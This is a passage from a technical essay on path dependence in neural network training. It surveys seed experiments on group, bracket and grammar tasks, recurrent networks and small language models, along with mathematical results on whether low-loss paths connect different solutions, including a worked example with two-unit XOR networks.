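Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc a hundredfold but the strip only tenfold. An ordinary bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2, and each completely flat direction lowers λ by 1/2. A solution with a lower λ is simpler in the sense that fewer of its parameters need precise values.

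The researchers recorded λ, the training loss and the overall size of the weights for all 10,000 networks at the end of training. Networks that learned S4 tended to have low values of all three. Those that learned A4×Z/2Z tended to have a higher λ and loss, though both were still lower than was typical for networks that learned neither group. The more common group, S4, was therefore also the simpler one as measured by λ.

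The evidence for a preference for simplicity is still fairly weak. Many networks that learned neither group also had a low λ and a low loss, and the researchers suspect that some had found a simple solution that matches no group. Training loss and λ were so closely correlated that the experiment can't separate them, and the researchers couldn't explain the correlation. Because they measured λ at the end of training, the result describes the solutions that training reached but doesn't show that a low λ led training to them. They also looked for a measure of the groups that would predict which one networks learn, but found none that always worked.

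The coefficient λ fell sharply whenever a network learned S5 or A5×Z/2Z, at the same time as the network's answers outside the training set became correct. In networks that learned neither group, λ sometimes stayed high and sometimes fell anyway.

### When the outcome is settled

If nothing is random after the start, the starting weights determine the rest of training, but a tiny change to the weights partway through might still alter the outcome. To find out when such changes stop mattering, the researchers took copies of a network saved at evenly spaced points in its training, added small random changes to the weights, and continued training from each copy.

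Early in training, such nudges could change which group the network learned. They stopped having this effect well before the network's answers on the test questions showed any sign of the outcome. One network that eventually learned S5 briefly moved towards A5×Z/2Z around epoch 600 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and became more sensitive to nudges again while it did so. This is path dependence, because a small chance disturbance while the network is still sensitive can determine which rule it ends up following.

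A second experiment tested whether networks keep a solution they have already learned. The researchers first trained networks on questions drawn at random from the whole of S5, and every network learned S5. They then continued training on only the 7,920 shared questions, which S5 fits perfectly. Even so, 7% of the networks partly lost S5 on the other questions, while still answering every shared question correctly. A few of these later recovered it. When the researchers repeated the experiment with A5×Z/2Z as the starting solution, 8% of the networks partly lost it.

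This transplant experiment is closer to the movement described in Hebbar and Hubinger's footnote than the counts are. More than 90% of the networks kept their solution, but training moved some away from a solution that already fitted the data, while their accuracy on the training set stayed perfect. However, losing part of one solution doesn't show that a network reached another. Perfect accuracy also doesn't guarantee that the loss stayed low, because a network can become much less confident before it gets an answer wrong.

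Many of the networks that learned neither group were still changing their answers to the test questions near the end of training, although their answers to the training questions had stopped changing. Networks that had learned a group no longer changed any answers. The researchers kept the learning rate (the size of each training step) constant, and they think the late changes would probably have been less noticeable if they had reduced it towards the end.

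We can't infer from the counts what lies between the S4 and A4×Z/2Z solutions in parameter space. The solutions could be in separate valleys with a ridge between them, or at opposite ends of a single valley with a level floor. Plain gradient descent runs downhill from a random starting point and stops when it reaches the floor, because the floor has no slope. Either landscape could therefore produce 650 networks at one solution and 50 at the other. The counts depend on how many starting points lead to each solution, not on how high the loss is between them. Distinguishing the two landscapes requires measuring that loss.

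Agreement between seeds would be just as ambiguous, since overdetermination could produce it even if no paths connected the solutions. But a spread does count against the footnote's conclusion. Whether or not paths join the two groups, the starting weights still affected which solution appeared after 3,000 epochs of training.

### Counting brackets or nesting them

Most networks in the group-intersection study followed neither of the rules on offer. A simpler task gives a cleaner split. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 transformers to label strings of up to 40 brackets as true or false. The training data fit two rules:

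- Counting: a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- Nesting: a string is true if, in addition, no closing bracket comes before the opening bracket it belongs to.

Every training string satisfied both the counting rule and the nesting rule, or neither. For example, `()(())` is true by both and `(()))` is false by both. The 1,000 test strings had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order, as in `)(`, so a counting network would classify them as true and a nesting network would classify them as false.

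All 270 networks correctly labelled at least 99% of new strings that resembled the training data. On the test strings, they fell into three clusters. Networks in the first counted brackets, and those in the second mostly followed the nesting rule. Those in the third gave nearly identical answers, which depended only on whether the first bracket was an opening bracket. Hebbar and Hubinger had asked whether training runs differ along a spectrum or fall into clusters, and on this task they mostly fall into clusters.

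Chance was only one cause of the clusters. The 270 networks covered 18 combinations of depth, number of attention heads per layer and weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero), each trained 15 times with five sets of starting weights and three orderings of the data. Depth and weight decay had the largest influence. Networks with one layer never learned nesting, while those with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending partly on chance. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one symbol at a time, consistently learned nesting in *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, an earlier workshop paper by Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024). So whether seeds matter on this task depends partly on the architecture.

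Weight decay made runs more alike, but it favoured the counting rule in networks with one or three layers and the nesting rule in networks with two. If weight decay favours simple solutions, the simplest solution must depend on the architecture.

The cluster of networks that judged strings by their first bracket is the most informative one for path dependence. These networks can't have used that rule on their training data, because it would mislabel half of the false strings. Li and colleagues think that a circuit for this shortcut forms early, and that the network later learns to suppress it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. Two findings fit this explanation. The cluster contained only one-layer networks trained without weight decay, and many one-layer networks that ended up counting had earlier scored the same on the test strings as the shortcut would. On this account, a circuit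 left over from early training can survive because it does no harm on the training data, and it disappears only when something other than the loss, such as weight decay, keeps the parameters moving.

Li and colleagues also studied the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier symbols to use. Networks with heads that tracked how deeply each bracket was nested were more likely to follow the nesting rule. But disabling such heads showed that some types had made the networks less likely to follow it. Networks in the same cluster could therefore contain similar-looking heads with different effects, and counting rules would not reveal this.

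### Grammar, and runs that never settle

In grammar, too, a network can learn either a surface rule or a structural one. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained transformers to turn statements into questions, using the same 50 seeds for each version of the training data. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a network has to move "does" to the front. It could use a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb, or a hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules move "does" in this sentence, but in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" the linear rule wrongly moves "doesn't".

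All the training questions fitted both rules, and every network reached 100% accuracy on new questions of the same kind. Which rule a network learned depended on a side task in the training data, in which it had to copy a statement. Some of these statements had centre embedding, where a clause sits between the subject and its verb, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table". When Qin and colleagues kept only copying examples of this type, the networks strongly tended to follow the hierarchical rule. When they removed all the copying examples, or kept only those without centre embedding, no network got above 75% on questions where the two rules give different answers.

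A network can use different rules for different kinds of sentence. In a second task, the networks changed verbs from past to present tense and had to match each verb to its subject rather than to the nearest noun. When the training data contained few sentences with centre embedding, the networks used the hierarchical rule only for test sentences with centre embedding.

Qin and colleagues then varied the mixture of sentences. Results were fairly consistent when the data clearly favoured one rule, but networks trained on a mixture of simple and complex sentences differed from seed to seed. Many of those networks hadn't settled by the end of training, and their accuracy on the separating questions kept changing while their accuracy on familiar ones stayed constant. The runs that settled were the ones that had learned one of the rules. The exception was networks trained on data with little variety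 in sentence structure, which memorised patterns from individual examples and were stable without learning either rule. Runs were least stable with an intermediate amount of variety.

The unsettled runs appear to support premise 3, that training moves along low-loss paths, because these networks passed through a series of different behaviours that all fitted the training data. But the data mixtures that kept networks moving also left them most different from one another. The footnote covers only movement, and movement alone didn't lead runs with different seeds to the same behaviour.

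### What widens or narrows the spread

Sorting networks by rule requires knowing the rules in advance. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) instead measured how far apart networks are. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry a hidden state (a list of numbers) from each step to the next. The four tasks were to remember the latest signal on each of several channels, compare two pulses separated by a delay, produce a wave of a requested frequency, and track position from speed and direction. For each setting, they trained 50 networks from different starting weights and stopped training each one when it reached the same low training loss.

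They then measured the spread among the networks at three levels:

- Behaviour: they tested the networks on trials twice as long as those in training (or with twice the delay, for the pulses) and took the standard deviation of the networks' errors.
- Dynamics: they fitted an equation to each network that predicts how its hidden state changes over time. They then compared the equations of every pair of networks, ignoring differences that a rotation or reflection would remove.
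- Weights: they compared the matrices of weights that connect the hidden neurons to each other, after reordering the neurons to match as closely as possible. In symbols, the distance is the smallest value of ‖W1 − PᵀW2P‖ over all reorderings P.

The table gives the effect of four changes on the spread.

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | narrower | wider | narrower |
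| Stronger feature learning | narrower | wider | wider |
| Larger network | narrower | narrower | narrower |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | narrower | narrower | narrower |

The effect of harder tasks is clearest in the memory task, which the researchers made harder by adding channels. Networks trained to remember more signals had to move further from their starting weights and ended further apart. Yet their hidden states changed over time in more similar ways, and they performed more consistently on long trials. This is another reason not to treat distance in parameter space as a measure of dissimilarity.

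Feature learning is the extent to which a network reshapes its internal representations during training instead of relying on its random initial ones. Huang and colleagues controlled its strength with a single number. Stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike on the training task but their performance on longer trials less alike, possibly because the networks overfitted.

Huang and colleagues found that adding parameters made runs more consistent at every level. This fits the argument about high dimensions, but they held the strength of feature learning fixed. In an ordinary set-up, widening a network tends to weaken feature learning, which can make training dynamics vary more between runs. The greater consistency could also have an explanation that doesn't involve paths, since a larger network may be more likely to find the same good solution from any starting point.

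These measurements also don't show how many different solutions appeared. Huang and colleagues treated networks with similar training loss as equivalent and left tasks with several qualitatively distinct solutions to future work. A narrower spread could mean that fewer solutions appeared, or that the networks were closer variants of one solution. Their measure of behaviour is also fairly coarse, because it counts two networks as alike if their errors on long trials are equally large, even if they fail in different ways.

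### Language models trained from several seeds

For ordinary text, nobody can list the competing rules beforehand, so researchers compare language models directly. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest public set of repeated runs, with ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards. Each run used about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The seed changed both the starting weights and how documents were shuffled and packed into batches.

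At each size, the runs scored about the same on multiple-choice tests. Only two of the 50 were outliers, both at the largest size and with sudden jumps in loss during training. But runs with similar scores often disagreed on individual questions. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On two science tests, κ between seeds rose to about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If the models spread their answers evenly over four options, a κ of 0.5 would mean two runs chose the same option about 62% of the time. Some of the disagreement could come from small models guessing on questions they can't answer, so it doesn't prove that the runs learned different circuits.

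Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten seeds and compared the full list of probabilities that each model assigns to the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all tokens s of p(s) log(p(s)/q(s)), where p and q are the probabilities from two runs. It is zero when the runs agree exactly. Over the 143,000 steps of training, it went through four phases:

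1. Until about step 16, all the models gave every token nearly the same probability, and the divergence hardly changed.
2. From step 16 to 256, the models learned how common each token is, and the runs became much more alike.
3. From step 256 to about 2,000, they began to use context, and the runs moved sharply apart.
4. After that, the runs slowly became more alike again, faster in larger models. The smallest models ended up about as different from one another as they had been at the start.

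The loss fell throughout, so the runs were improving even as they moved apart. The last phase is the best sign in these data that the effects of early accidents fade, and it also depends on size in the direction the argument predicts. But it has an ordinary explanation, because all the runs are trained to match the same text, and any two models that match it well must give similar probabilities, whatever their circuits. The differences between words fit this explanation. Fehlauer and colleagues found good agreement on common words and function words such as "the", but on rare words the runs finished further apart than they had started.

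Some attention heads also recur across training runs more consistently than others. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 variants of a small language model, most of them 50 times each. They matched each attention head in one run to the head in the same layer of another run with the most similar attention pattern over a fixed set of prompts. Heads in the first and last layers usually had close matches, but those in the middle layers didn't. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. Using an optimiser with a different form of weight decay made heads in the deeper models more consistent and barely changed how well the models predicted text.

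The residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output, was more consistent between runs than the heads were. Bali and colleagues suggest that this is why runs with different heads give similar outputs. But they measured the two on different scales, so the size of the gap doesn't mean much. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four seeds of one small model and also finds strong large-scale similarity, with all four arranging their responses to different text patterns in much the same way. The cause of the smaller differences between the seeds is unknown.

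Concluding that two runs have different circuits requires knowing how much of the difference comes from the method used to find them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares two automated methods on the same models and tasks. The two methods' circuits shared only 23% of their combined components, less than the 56% overlap between circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks.

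Sparse autoencoders, which are trained to break a model's internal activity into features, also vary with the training seed. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that when an autoencoder was retrained on the same model, about 92% of features had a match if the autoencoder had 512 features, but only about 55% did if it had 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average match of 93% for an autoencoder with 15 features. If large autoencoders trained on two language models share only half their features, the models themselves may therefore not differ at all.

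A circuit's parts can also change within a single run. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) follows circuits through the training of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It uses one run of each size, so it doesn't compare seeds. In one task, the model must complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads find the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and others, called name movers, copy the remaining name to the output.

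In the model with 160 million parameters, one name mover formed after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped doing the job at about 30 billion. Other heads took over roles dropped in this way, and the model's performance held up. By the measures Tigges and colleagues used, the three-step algorithm stayed in place throughout, and the larger models used much the same one. They warn that results may differ on harder tasks, which may allow more algorithms. In this case, each replacement did the same step as the head before it, so the way the model divided up the task hardly changed.

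## Mathematical arguments that high dimension makes paths plentiful

Repeated runs show where training ends but not what lies between the end points. Hebbar and Hubinger's footnote assumes that low-loss paths join them, because such paths are "always abundant" in high dimensions. Several mathematical results sound like that claim, but they don't all prove the same thing. It could mean any of these:

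- There are few traps. Gradient descent rarely meets a point that is lower than everything around it but still has a high loss.
- Solutions are connected. A low-loss path joins any two of them.
- There are many routes. If one low-loss path joins two solutions, a great many others do too.

Premise 2 requires solutions to be connected, and the word "abundant" suggests that many routes connect them. A loss can have no traps and still have disconnected solutions. One example is the loss (x1² − 1)² + … + (xn² − 1)² for n numbers x1, …, xn. It is zero when every number is 1 or −1, and it has no other minima, so it has no traps. But its 2^n solutions are isolated points. To get from one to another, at least one number has to change sign, and as it passes through zero, its term alone adds 1 to the loss, however large n is.

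*Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization* (Freeman and Bruna, 2016) proves the converse. If the networks with loss at or below a given level form one connected set, and this is true for every level, then every strict local minimum is also a global minimum. Connectedness would require a path from a poor minimum to a better network along which the loss never exceeds its starting value, but every path out of a strict local minimum raises the loss at first.

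### Why a random landscape has few traps

The argument about traps starts from critical points, where the gradient is zero and plain gradient descent stops. A critical point is a minimum if the loss curves upwards in every direction. If the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, the point is a saddle, and a small nudge can let the loss start falling again. In n dimensions there are n separate curvatures. If each were equally likely to be upward or downward, independently of the others, a critical point would be a minimum with probability 2^−n. That is 1 in 512 for the nine parameters of the XOR networks, and about 8 × 10^−31 for a network with 100 parameters.

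In the standard random model, the curvatures are the eigenvalues of a random symmetric matrix. These eigenvalues tend to spread out, so they seldom all have the same sign, and minima are even rarer than if the signs were independent coin tosses. With n = 2, a critical point is a minimum about 15% of the time, compared with 25% for coin tosses. For large n, the probability falls roughly as 3^(−n²/4), which is about 10^−1193 when n = 100.

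In 2014 Yann Dauphin and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to argue that saddles, rather than poor minima, are the main difficulty in training large networks. Saddles may be less of a problem than that suggests, because later proofs, as Freeman and Bruna note, showed that they slow gradient descent but don't trap it.

These arguments concern the share of critical points that are minima, but even a tiny share can amount to a huge number of minima. The function at the start of this section has 3^n critical points. When n = 100, only about one in 4 × 10^17 of them is a minimum, but that still leaves about 10^30 minima, with no low-loss path between any two.

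A network's loss isn't a random function either. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, points out that models with bad local minima are easy to construct. It also discusses linear networks, which have no ReLU or similar function between their layers. All their local minima are global, but linear networks with more than three layers have some saddles with no downward curvature. The loss can still decrease from these saddles, but the curvature doesn't show in which direction.

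### Percolation on a hypercube

Evolutionary biologists ask a similar question about how a population can move from one successful combination of genes to another when every combination halfway between them may be fatal. In the 1990s Sergey Gavrilets argued that this is much less of an obstacle than it looks, because organisms have so many genes.

Suppose an organism has n genes, each in one of two versions. Its possible genotypes are the 2^n corners of an n-dimensional hypercube, and a single mutation moves it to one of n neighbouring corners. Suppose also that each corner is viable with probability p, independently of the others, so a viable corner has about np viable neighbours. If np is below 1, chains of viable corners soon end, but if it is above 1, they tend to branch faster than they end, and a giant connected set appears that runs through the whole cube. The threshold is therefore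 about p = 1/n. With 1,000 genes, the giant set appears when slightly more than 0.1% of genotypes are viable.

This is the closest thing to a derivation of the footnote's claim, if viability stands for low loss. It supports the idea that solutions are connected, but not that every pair is. At p = 0.2%, the giant connected set contains about 80% of the viable corners, and the rest are in small sets separate from it.

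It can also support many routes. Consider two viable corners that differ in all 1,000 genes. The shortest routes between them change each gene once, in any order, so there are 1,000! such routes, each with 999 corners in between. The expected number of fully viable routes is 1,000! × p^999. At p = 0.2% this is about 10^−129, so any viable route between the two corners is almost certainly longer. At p = 0.3% the expected number is about 10^47.

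These results assume that each corner is viable at random, independently of the others. Under that assumption, most viable corners can be connected even when only 0.2% of all corners are viable. Suppose instead that a corner is viable unless exactly 500 of its 1,000 genes are in the second version. About 2.5% of corners have exactly 500, so 97.5% are viable. But each mutation changes the count by one, so every path from 499 to 501 passes through 500, and the viable corners form two halves with no viable path between them.

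Low-loss networks come in clumps, because most small changes to a good network leave it fairly good. For a task with 100 yes-or-no training examples, a network that answered by coin toss would get them all right with probability 2^−100. If that were the share of networks with low loss, and they were placed independently at random instead of in clumps, the threshold would require about 10^30 parameters. Whether one clump touches another depends on the task and the architecture, and can't be determined from the share of low-loss networks alone.

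### Counting dimensions

A more direct argument is that a large network has more parameters than its training data can determine. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) made this precise. Each training example imposes one equation, because the network's output on that example must equal the target. One equation usually removes one dimension, just as one equation in three-dimensional space leaves a surface. A network with n parameters and m examples should therefore have an (n − m)-dimensional set of perfect solutions. For a million parameters and 10,000 examples, this set has 990,000 dimensions.

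Cooper's theorem requires a smooth activation function, which excludes relu because of its sharp corner. The result holds generically, meaning that it may require an arbitrarily small change to the targets. The set of solutions may be empty, although Cooper proves that it isn't for a class of smoothed relu networks whose last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples. If the network has several outputs, each output of each example counts as a separate equation.

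Cooper also shows that, at these solutions, the loss normally curves upwards in m directions, is flat in n − m, and curves downwards in none. So the coin-toss model of the saddle argument fails at the points that matter most here.

The count doesn't help when the equations outnumber the parameters. The largest PolyPythias models trained on more than 700 tokens per parameter, so by this count they shouldn't have any perfect solutions. Even for networks with more parameters than examples, the theory is limited. According to a follow-up, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), mathematicians know least about networks with only a mild surplus of parameters, which includes most real networks.

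When the dimension count applies and the set of solutions has at least two dimensions, infinitely many paths join any two solutions on the same connected piece. Cooper doesn't claim that the set has only one piece, and counting dimensions can't show that it does.

Adding parameters does not necessarily connect separate sets of solutions. One of the smallest possible networks multiplies its input by x, then by y, and has to return it unchanged, so its perfect solutions satisfy xy = 1. With two parameters and one equation, the solutions form a curve. The curve has two pieces, one where x and y are both positive and one where both are negative. No path of solutions joins them, because x would have to pass through zero. If the network has a third parameter z that it doesn't use, the solutions form a surface instead of a curve, but the surface is still in two pieces for the same reason. This remains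 true for any number of unused parameters.

A second hidden unit, with parameters u and v, would connect the solutions x = y = 1 and x = y = −1. The equation becomes xy + uv = 1. Starting from x = y = 1 and u = v = 0, x and y can shrink together to 0 while uv grows to 1, so that the second unit computes the whole output. Then x and y can move together from 0 to −1 while uv returns to 0, leaving the first unit to compute the output again. High dimension helps here because the new parameters form a unit that can compute what the first one did.

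### Joining the two XOR networks

Networks A and B are small enough that we can check by hand whether a path joins them. Each network multiplies the value of each hidden unit by an output weight, then adds the results. Both output weights are 1 in A, while in B they are 1 and −2.

If a path of zero loss led from A to B, one output weight would have to change from 1 to −2, whatever the order of B's units, and would pass through zero on the way. At that point its unit would contribute nothing, so the other unit would have to compute XOR with only the output bias added.

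A single relu unit can't compute XOR. Its output depends on one weighted sum, s = w1x1 + w2x2 + b, and as s increases, the output either never falls or never rises. To compute XOR, the values of s at (0, 1) and (1, 0) would both have to be above the values at (0, 0) and (1, 1), or both below them. Either way, s(0, 1) + s(1, 0) would differ from s(0, 0) + s(1, 1). But these two sums are always equal, because each contains w1 once, w2 once and b twice.

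At best, one unit gets one corner right and outputs the average of the other three answers at the remaining corners. This leaves a mean squared error of 1/6, or about 0.17, so every path between A and B has a barrier of at least that height. For comparison, a network that always answers 0.5 has an error of 0.25. At the midpoint of the straight line between A and B, the network computes relu(x1) − 0.5 relu(x2 − 0.5), and its mean squared error is 0.53. Swapping B's hidden units before drawing the line gives the same error.

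A and B are separated by networks with an output weight of exactly zero. These networks take up no volume in the nine-dimensional parameter space, but they stretch right across it, so every path from A to B must cross them. Counting dimensions doesn't reveal this barrier. Nine parameters and four examples should leave a five-dimensional set of perfect solutions, though Cooper's theorem doesn't strictly apply because relu isn't smooth. Near A, the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) leave both hidden units off, so they impose the same condition on the output bias, and part of the set has six dimensions, none of which leads to B.

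With four hidden units, the wall disappears. Start with A in the first two units and output weights of zero on the other two. The path has two stages:

1. Change the incoming weights and biases of the spare units until they match B's. Their output weights are zero, so the output doesn't change.
2. Gradually change the four output weights from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1, −2). At each moment, the output is (1 − t) times A's output plus t times B's, with t going from 0 to 1. A and B agree on the four training inputs, so the mixture gives the right answer on all of them and the loss stays at zero.

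One spare unit is actually enough, if A's units change into B's gradually. Set the spare unit to relu(x1 + x2 − 1), with an output weight of zero. Then let s go from 0 to 1 in

- relu(x1 − (1 − s)x2) + relu(x2 − (1 − s)x1) − 2s relu(x1 + x2 − 1)

and after that let t go from 0 to 1 in

- relu(x1 + t x2) + relu((1 − t)x2) − 2 relu(x1 + x2 − 1).

Substituting the four training inputs gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 at every step. The table lists the network at the start, at the point where the two formulas meet, and at the end.

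| Stage | First unit | Second unit | Third unit, with its output weight | Output at (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (A) | relu(x1 − x2) | relu(x2 − x1) | 0 × relu(x1 + x2 − 1) | 0 |
| Middle | relu(x1) | relu(x2) | −2 × relu(x1 + x2 − 1) | 1 |
| End (B) | relu(x1 + x2) | 0 | −2 × relu(x1 + x2 − 1) | 1 |

The network in the middle row is a different factorisation. It has one unit for each input and a third unit that corrects the total when both inputs are on.

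So premise 2 is false for A and B at width 2 and true at width 3. These paths join dissimilar solutions, and the network's behaviour changes along the way. At (0.5, 0.5), the output takes every value from 0 to 1 while the training loss stays constant. A low-loss path between two networks therefore doesn't guarantee that they, or the networks between them, treat new inputs alike.

The method with four units works for any task and any two networks with one hidden layer, as long as each network uses at most half of the available units and the loss is convex in the network's output, as squared error and cross-entropy are. Convexity means that a mixture of two outputs never has a higher loss than the same mixture of their losses. The mixture in the second stage therefore never has a higher loss than the worse of the two networks.

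### Networks with room for every pair

A trained network may not have half its units idle, so proving that *every* pair of solutions is connected requires first freeing some units. The known way to do this requires a very wide layer.

*On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) proves two results for a network trained on N examples. If one hidden layer has at least N units, then from any starting point there is a path along which the loss never rises and approaches its lowest possible value. If the first hidden layer has at least 2N units, any two settings of the network's parameters can be joined by a path on which the loss never exceeds that of the worse one. A follow-up, *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021), reduces the 2N requirement to N + 1.

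The proof with N + 1 units extends the XOR construction. Each first-layer unit's responses to the N training examples form a list of N numbers. Among N + 1 such lists, at least one must be a weighted sum of the others. The network can therefore drop that unit if the other units' output weights change to compensate. Along the path, this change happens gradually, without affecting the loss, until the redundant unit is idle. The idle unit then changes to match a unit in the other network. Repeating these steps makes the two first layers match one unit at a time, and an earlier theorem connects the remaining layers.

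These theorems cover all pairs of networks, including dissimilar solutions, so they are the strongest support for premise 2. They assume that each later layer is narrower than the one before and that the activation function keeps rising over its whole range. The second assumption excludes ordinary relu but allows leaky relu, which multiplies negative inputs by a small number instead of setting them to 0. XOR has four examples, so N + 1 is five units. A and B needed only three, but five would be enough for every pair of leaky relu networks.

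The width condition is impractical for realistic amounts of data. An image classifier with 60,000 training pictures would need 60,001 units in its first hidden layer. If each token counts as an example, a language model trained on 300 billion tokens would need over 300 billion units in one layer. The proof doesn't apply to narrower networks, though they may still be connected.

Nguyen shows that the condition can't be relaxed in general, using an example in which N units are too few. The example compares a network with a copy in which two hidden units have swapped places. Suppose the targets include as many linearly independent rows as there are hidden units. The units' responses to the corresponding training examples form a square matrix. A perfect solution requires this matrix to have a non-zero determinant, but swapping two units reverses the determinant's sign. Any continuous path from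 the network to its copy must therefore pass through a point where the determinant is zero and the network can't fit the data perfectly.

This has limited relevance to the footnote. It requires at least as many outputs as hidden units, and the two solutions it separates are the same network with different labels. Since both solutions behave identically, the wall between them doesn't put any behaviour out of reach of training, as a wall like the one between A and B could.

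A theorem can also fall short by connecting only copies of the same solution. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) studies how the pieces of a wide network's zero-loss set fit together, assuming that the smallest network with zero loss is unique apart from the order of its units. XOR breaks this assumption, since A and B are both perfect solutions of the smallest possible width and neither is a reordering of the other. When the assumption holds, there is only one factorisation at the smallest width, so connecting wider versions of it is little evidence that dissimilar solutions are connected.

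*When Are Solutions Connected in Deep Networks?* (2021) allows narrower layers by considering only the solutions that stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on random batches) tends to find. Layer widths can then grow more slowly than the number of examples. The guarantee in its main theorem depends on how well the network would perform if a group of at least half the units in each layer fed a smaller sub-network, retrained for the purpose, in the layers above. The better these sub-networks perform, the lower the loss that the theorem guarantees along the path. The network must again have spare capacity, but researchers have to check for it in the trained network instead of deducing it from the width.

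### Barriers that shrink with width

Other results allow a small loss barrier between networks and bound how quickly it shrinks as the networks get wider. Freeman and Bruna proved the first of these for networks with a single layer of relu units. Their loss is averaged over the full input distribution, not just a training set, and includes a penalty on the output weights. They show that two networks below a given loss can be joined by a path along which the loss exceeds that level by at most a constant times width^(−1/d), where d is the input dimension.

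In a wide layer, some units are bound to have nearly the same incoming weights. Merging such units hardly changes the output and leaves some of them idle. The construction then places a small, good network in the idle units and shifts the output weights to it, as in the XOR example. It does this from both ends of the path.

*From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (Baturin, 2026) extends the method to losses with bounded steepness, which include cross-entropy but not squared error. The network has no biases, and each unit's vector of incoming weights has length at most 1. If two networks both have losses below a fixed level somewhat above the best achievable, the barrier between them shrinks at least as fast as width^(−1/(d − 1)). For networks close to the best achievable loss, the guaranteed rate is width^(−1/(d + 1)). With a single input, four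 units are enough to remove the barrier.

These exponents greatly affect how much the width must increase to halve the guaranteed limit on the barrier. The following table gives the factor for each limit. The last row is for images of 28 × 28 pixels.

| Number of inputs | Freeman and Bruna | Baturin, fixed loss | Baturin, near the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 32 |
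| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 2,048 |
| 784 | about 10^236 | about 5 × 10^235 | about 2 × 10^236 |

These guarantees are almost useless in practice for data with many inputs, but they are worst-case limits, and the actual barriers may be far smaller.

Baturin checked this on 900 pairs of small trained networks with one, two or four inputs and 8 to 128 hidden units, using two methods to find paths. For some pairs with eight units, neither method found a low-loss path. For all 720 pairs with at least 16 units, loss on the better of the two paths rose above the chosen loss by at most 0.000017, and by at most 0.14% of that loss. Loss on the straight line between the same networks rose by about 0.048 in the median case. One of the methods was the construction from the proof, so the proof describes paths that exist at modest widths.

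The set-up made the construction easier, because the penalty on output weights tends to switch units off. In networks with 32 or more units, training always left at least four idle, so the paths started with the spare units that the construction needs. Baturin also tried networks rewritten so that every unit was active. Merging similar units still freed at least four each time and raised the loss by at most 0.014. But he made these networks by duplicating the units of sparser ones, so they are easier to compress than a network whose units all do different things.

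### Data and optimisers that keep solutions apart

No theorem can guarantee, for every data set, that low-loss paths connect the good solutions of a network of fixed width. Freeman and Bruna give an example with two clusters of inputs and a network with two ReLU units. Swapping the units gives an equally good network. Any path between the original and swapped networks must pass through a point where both units' incoming weights lie along the same line, and the loss there is at least 1/2, however small the original loss was.

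Relu networks of any size can have zero-loss solutions that no zero-loss path connects. If a network's own outputs are used as its training labels, the network has zero loss, and so does a copy with its hidden units reordered. A relu network divides its inputs into regions, and any path to the copy has to change these regions, which makes some outputs differ from the labels. The loss therefore rises above zero along the way, though for wide networks it may rise only slightly. In linear networks with wide enough hidden layers, by contrast, the low-loss sets are connected whatever the data.

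In the sharpest recent counterexample, the separated solutions aren't copies of each other. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into parameter changes. AdamW is the standard choice for large models, and Muon is newer. With weight decay, AdamW favours solutions in which no single weight is large, while Muon favours solutions whose weight matrices don't stretch any input too much.

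Their example uses a network with two relu units and no biases, and inputs that come in opposite pairs, x and −x. A unit without a bias can respond to x or −x but not both. Every target is non-zero, so every input needs a unit that responds to it, and the two units must split each pair. With d pairs, there are up to 2^d ways to do this. To change from one to another, a unit has to stop responding to x before it can start responding to −x. In between, it responds to neither, and the other unit can respond to only one, so the network outputs 0 for an input whose target isn't 0.

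Each division of the inputs therefore has its own set of perfect solutions, disconnected from the others. Zhang and colleagues choose the data so that the solution with the smallest individual weights, which AdamW favours, and the solution with the least stretching, which Muon favours, are in different sets. On any path between AdamW's solutions and Muon's, the loss reaches at least 1/2. The choice of optimizer, which a training team might regard as a technical detail, then decides which division of labour the network ends up with.

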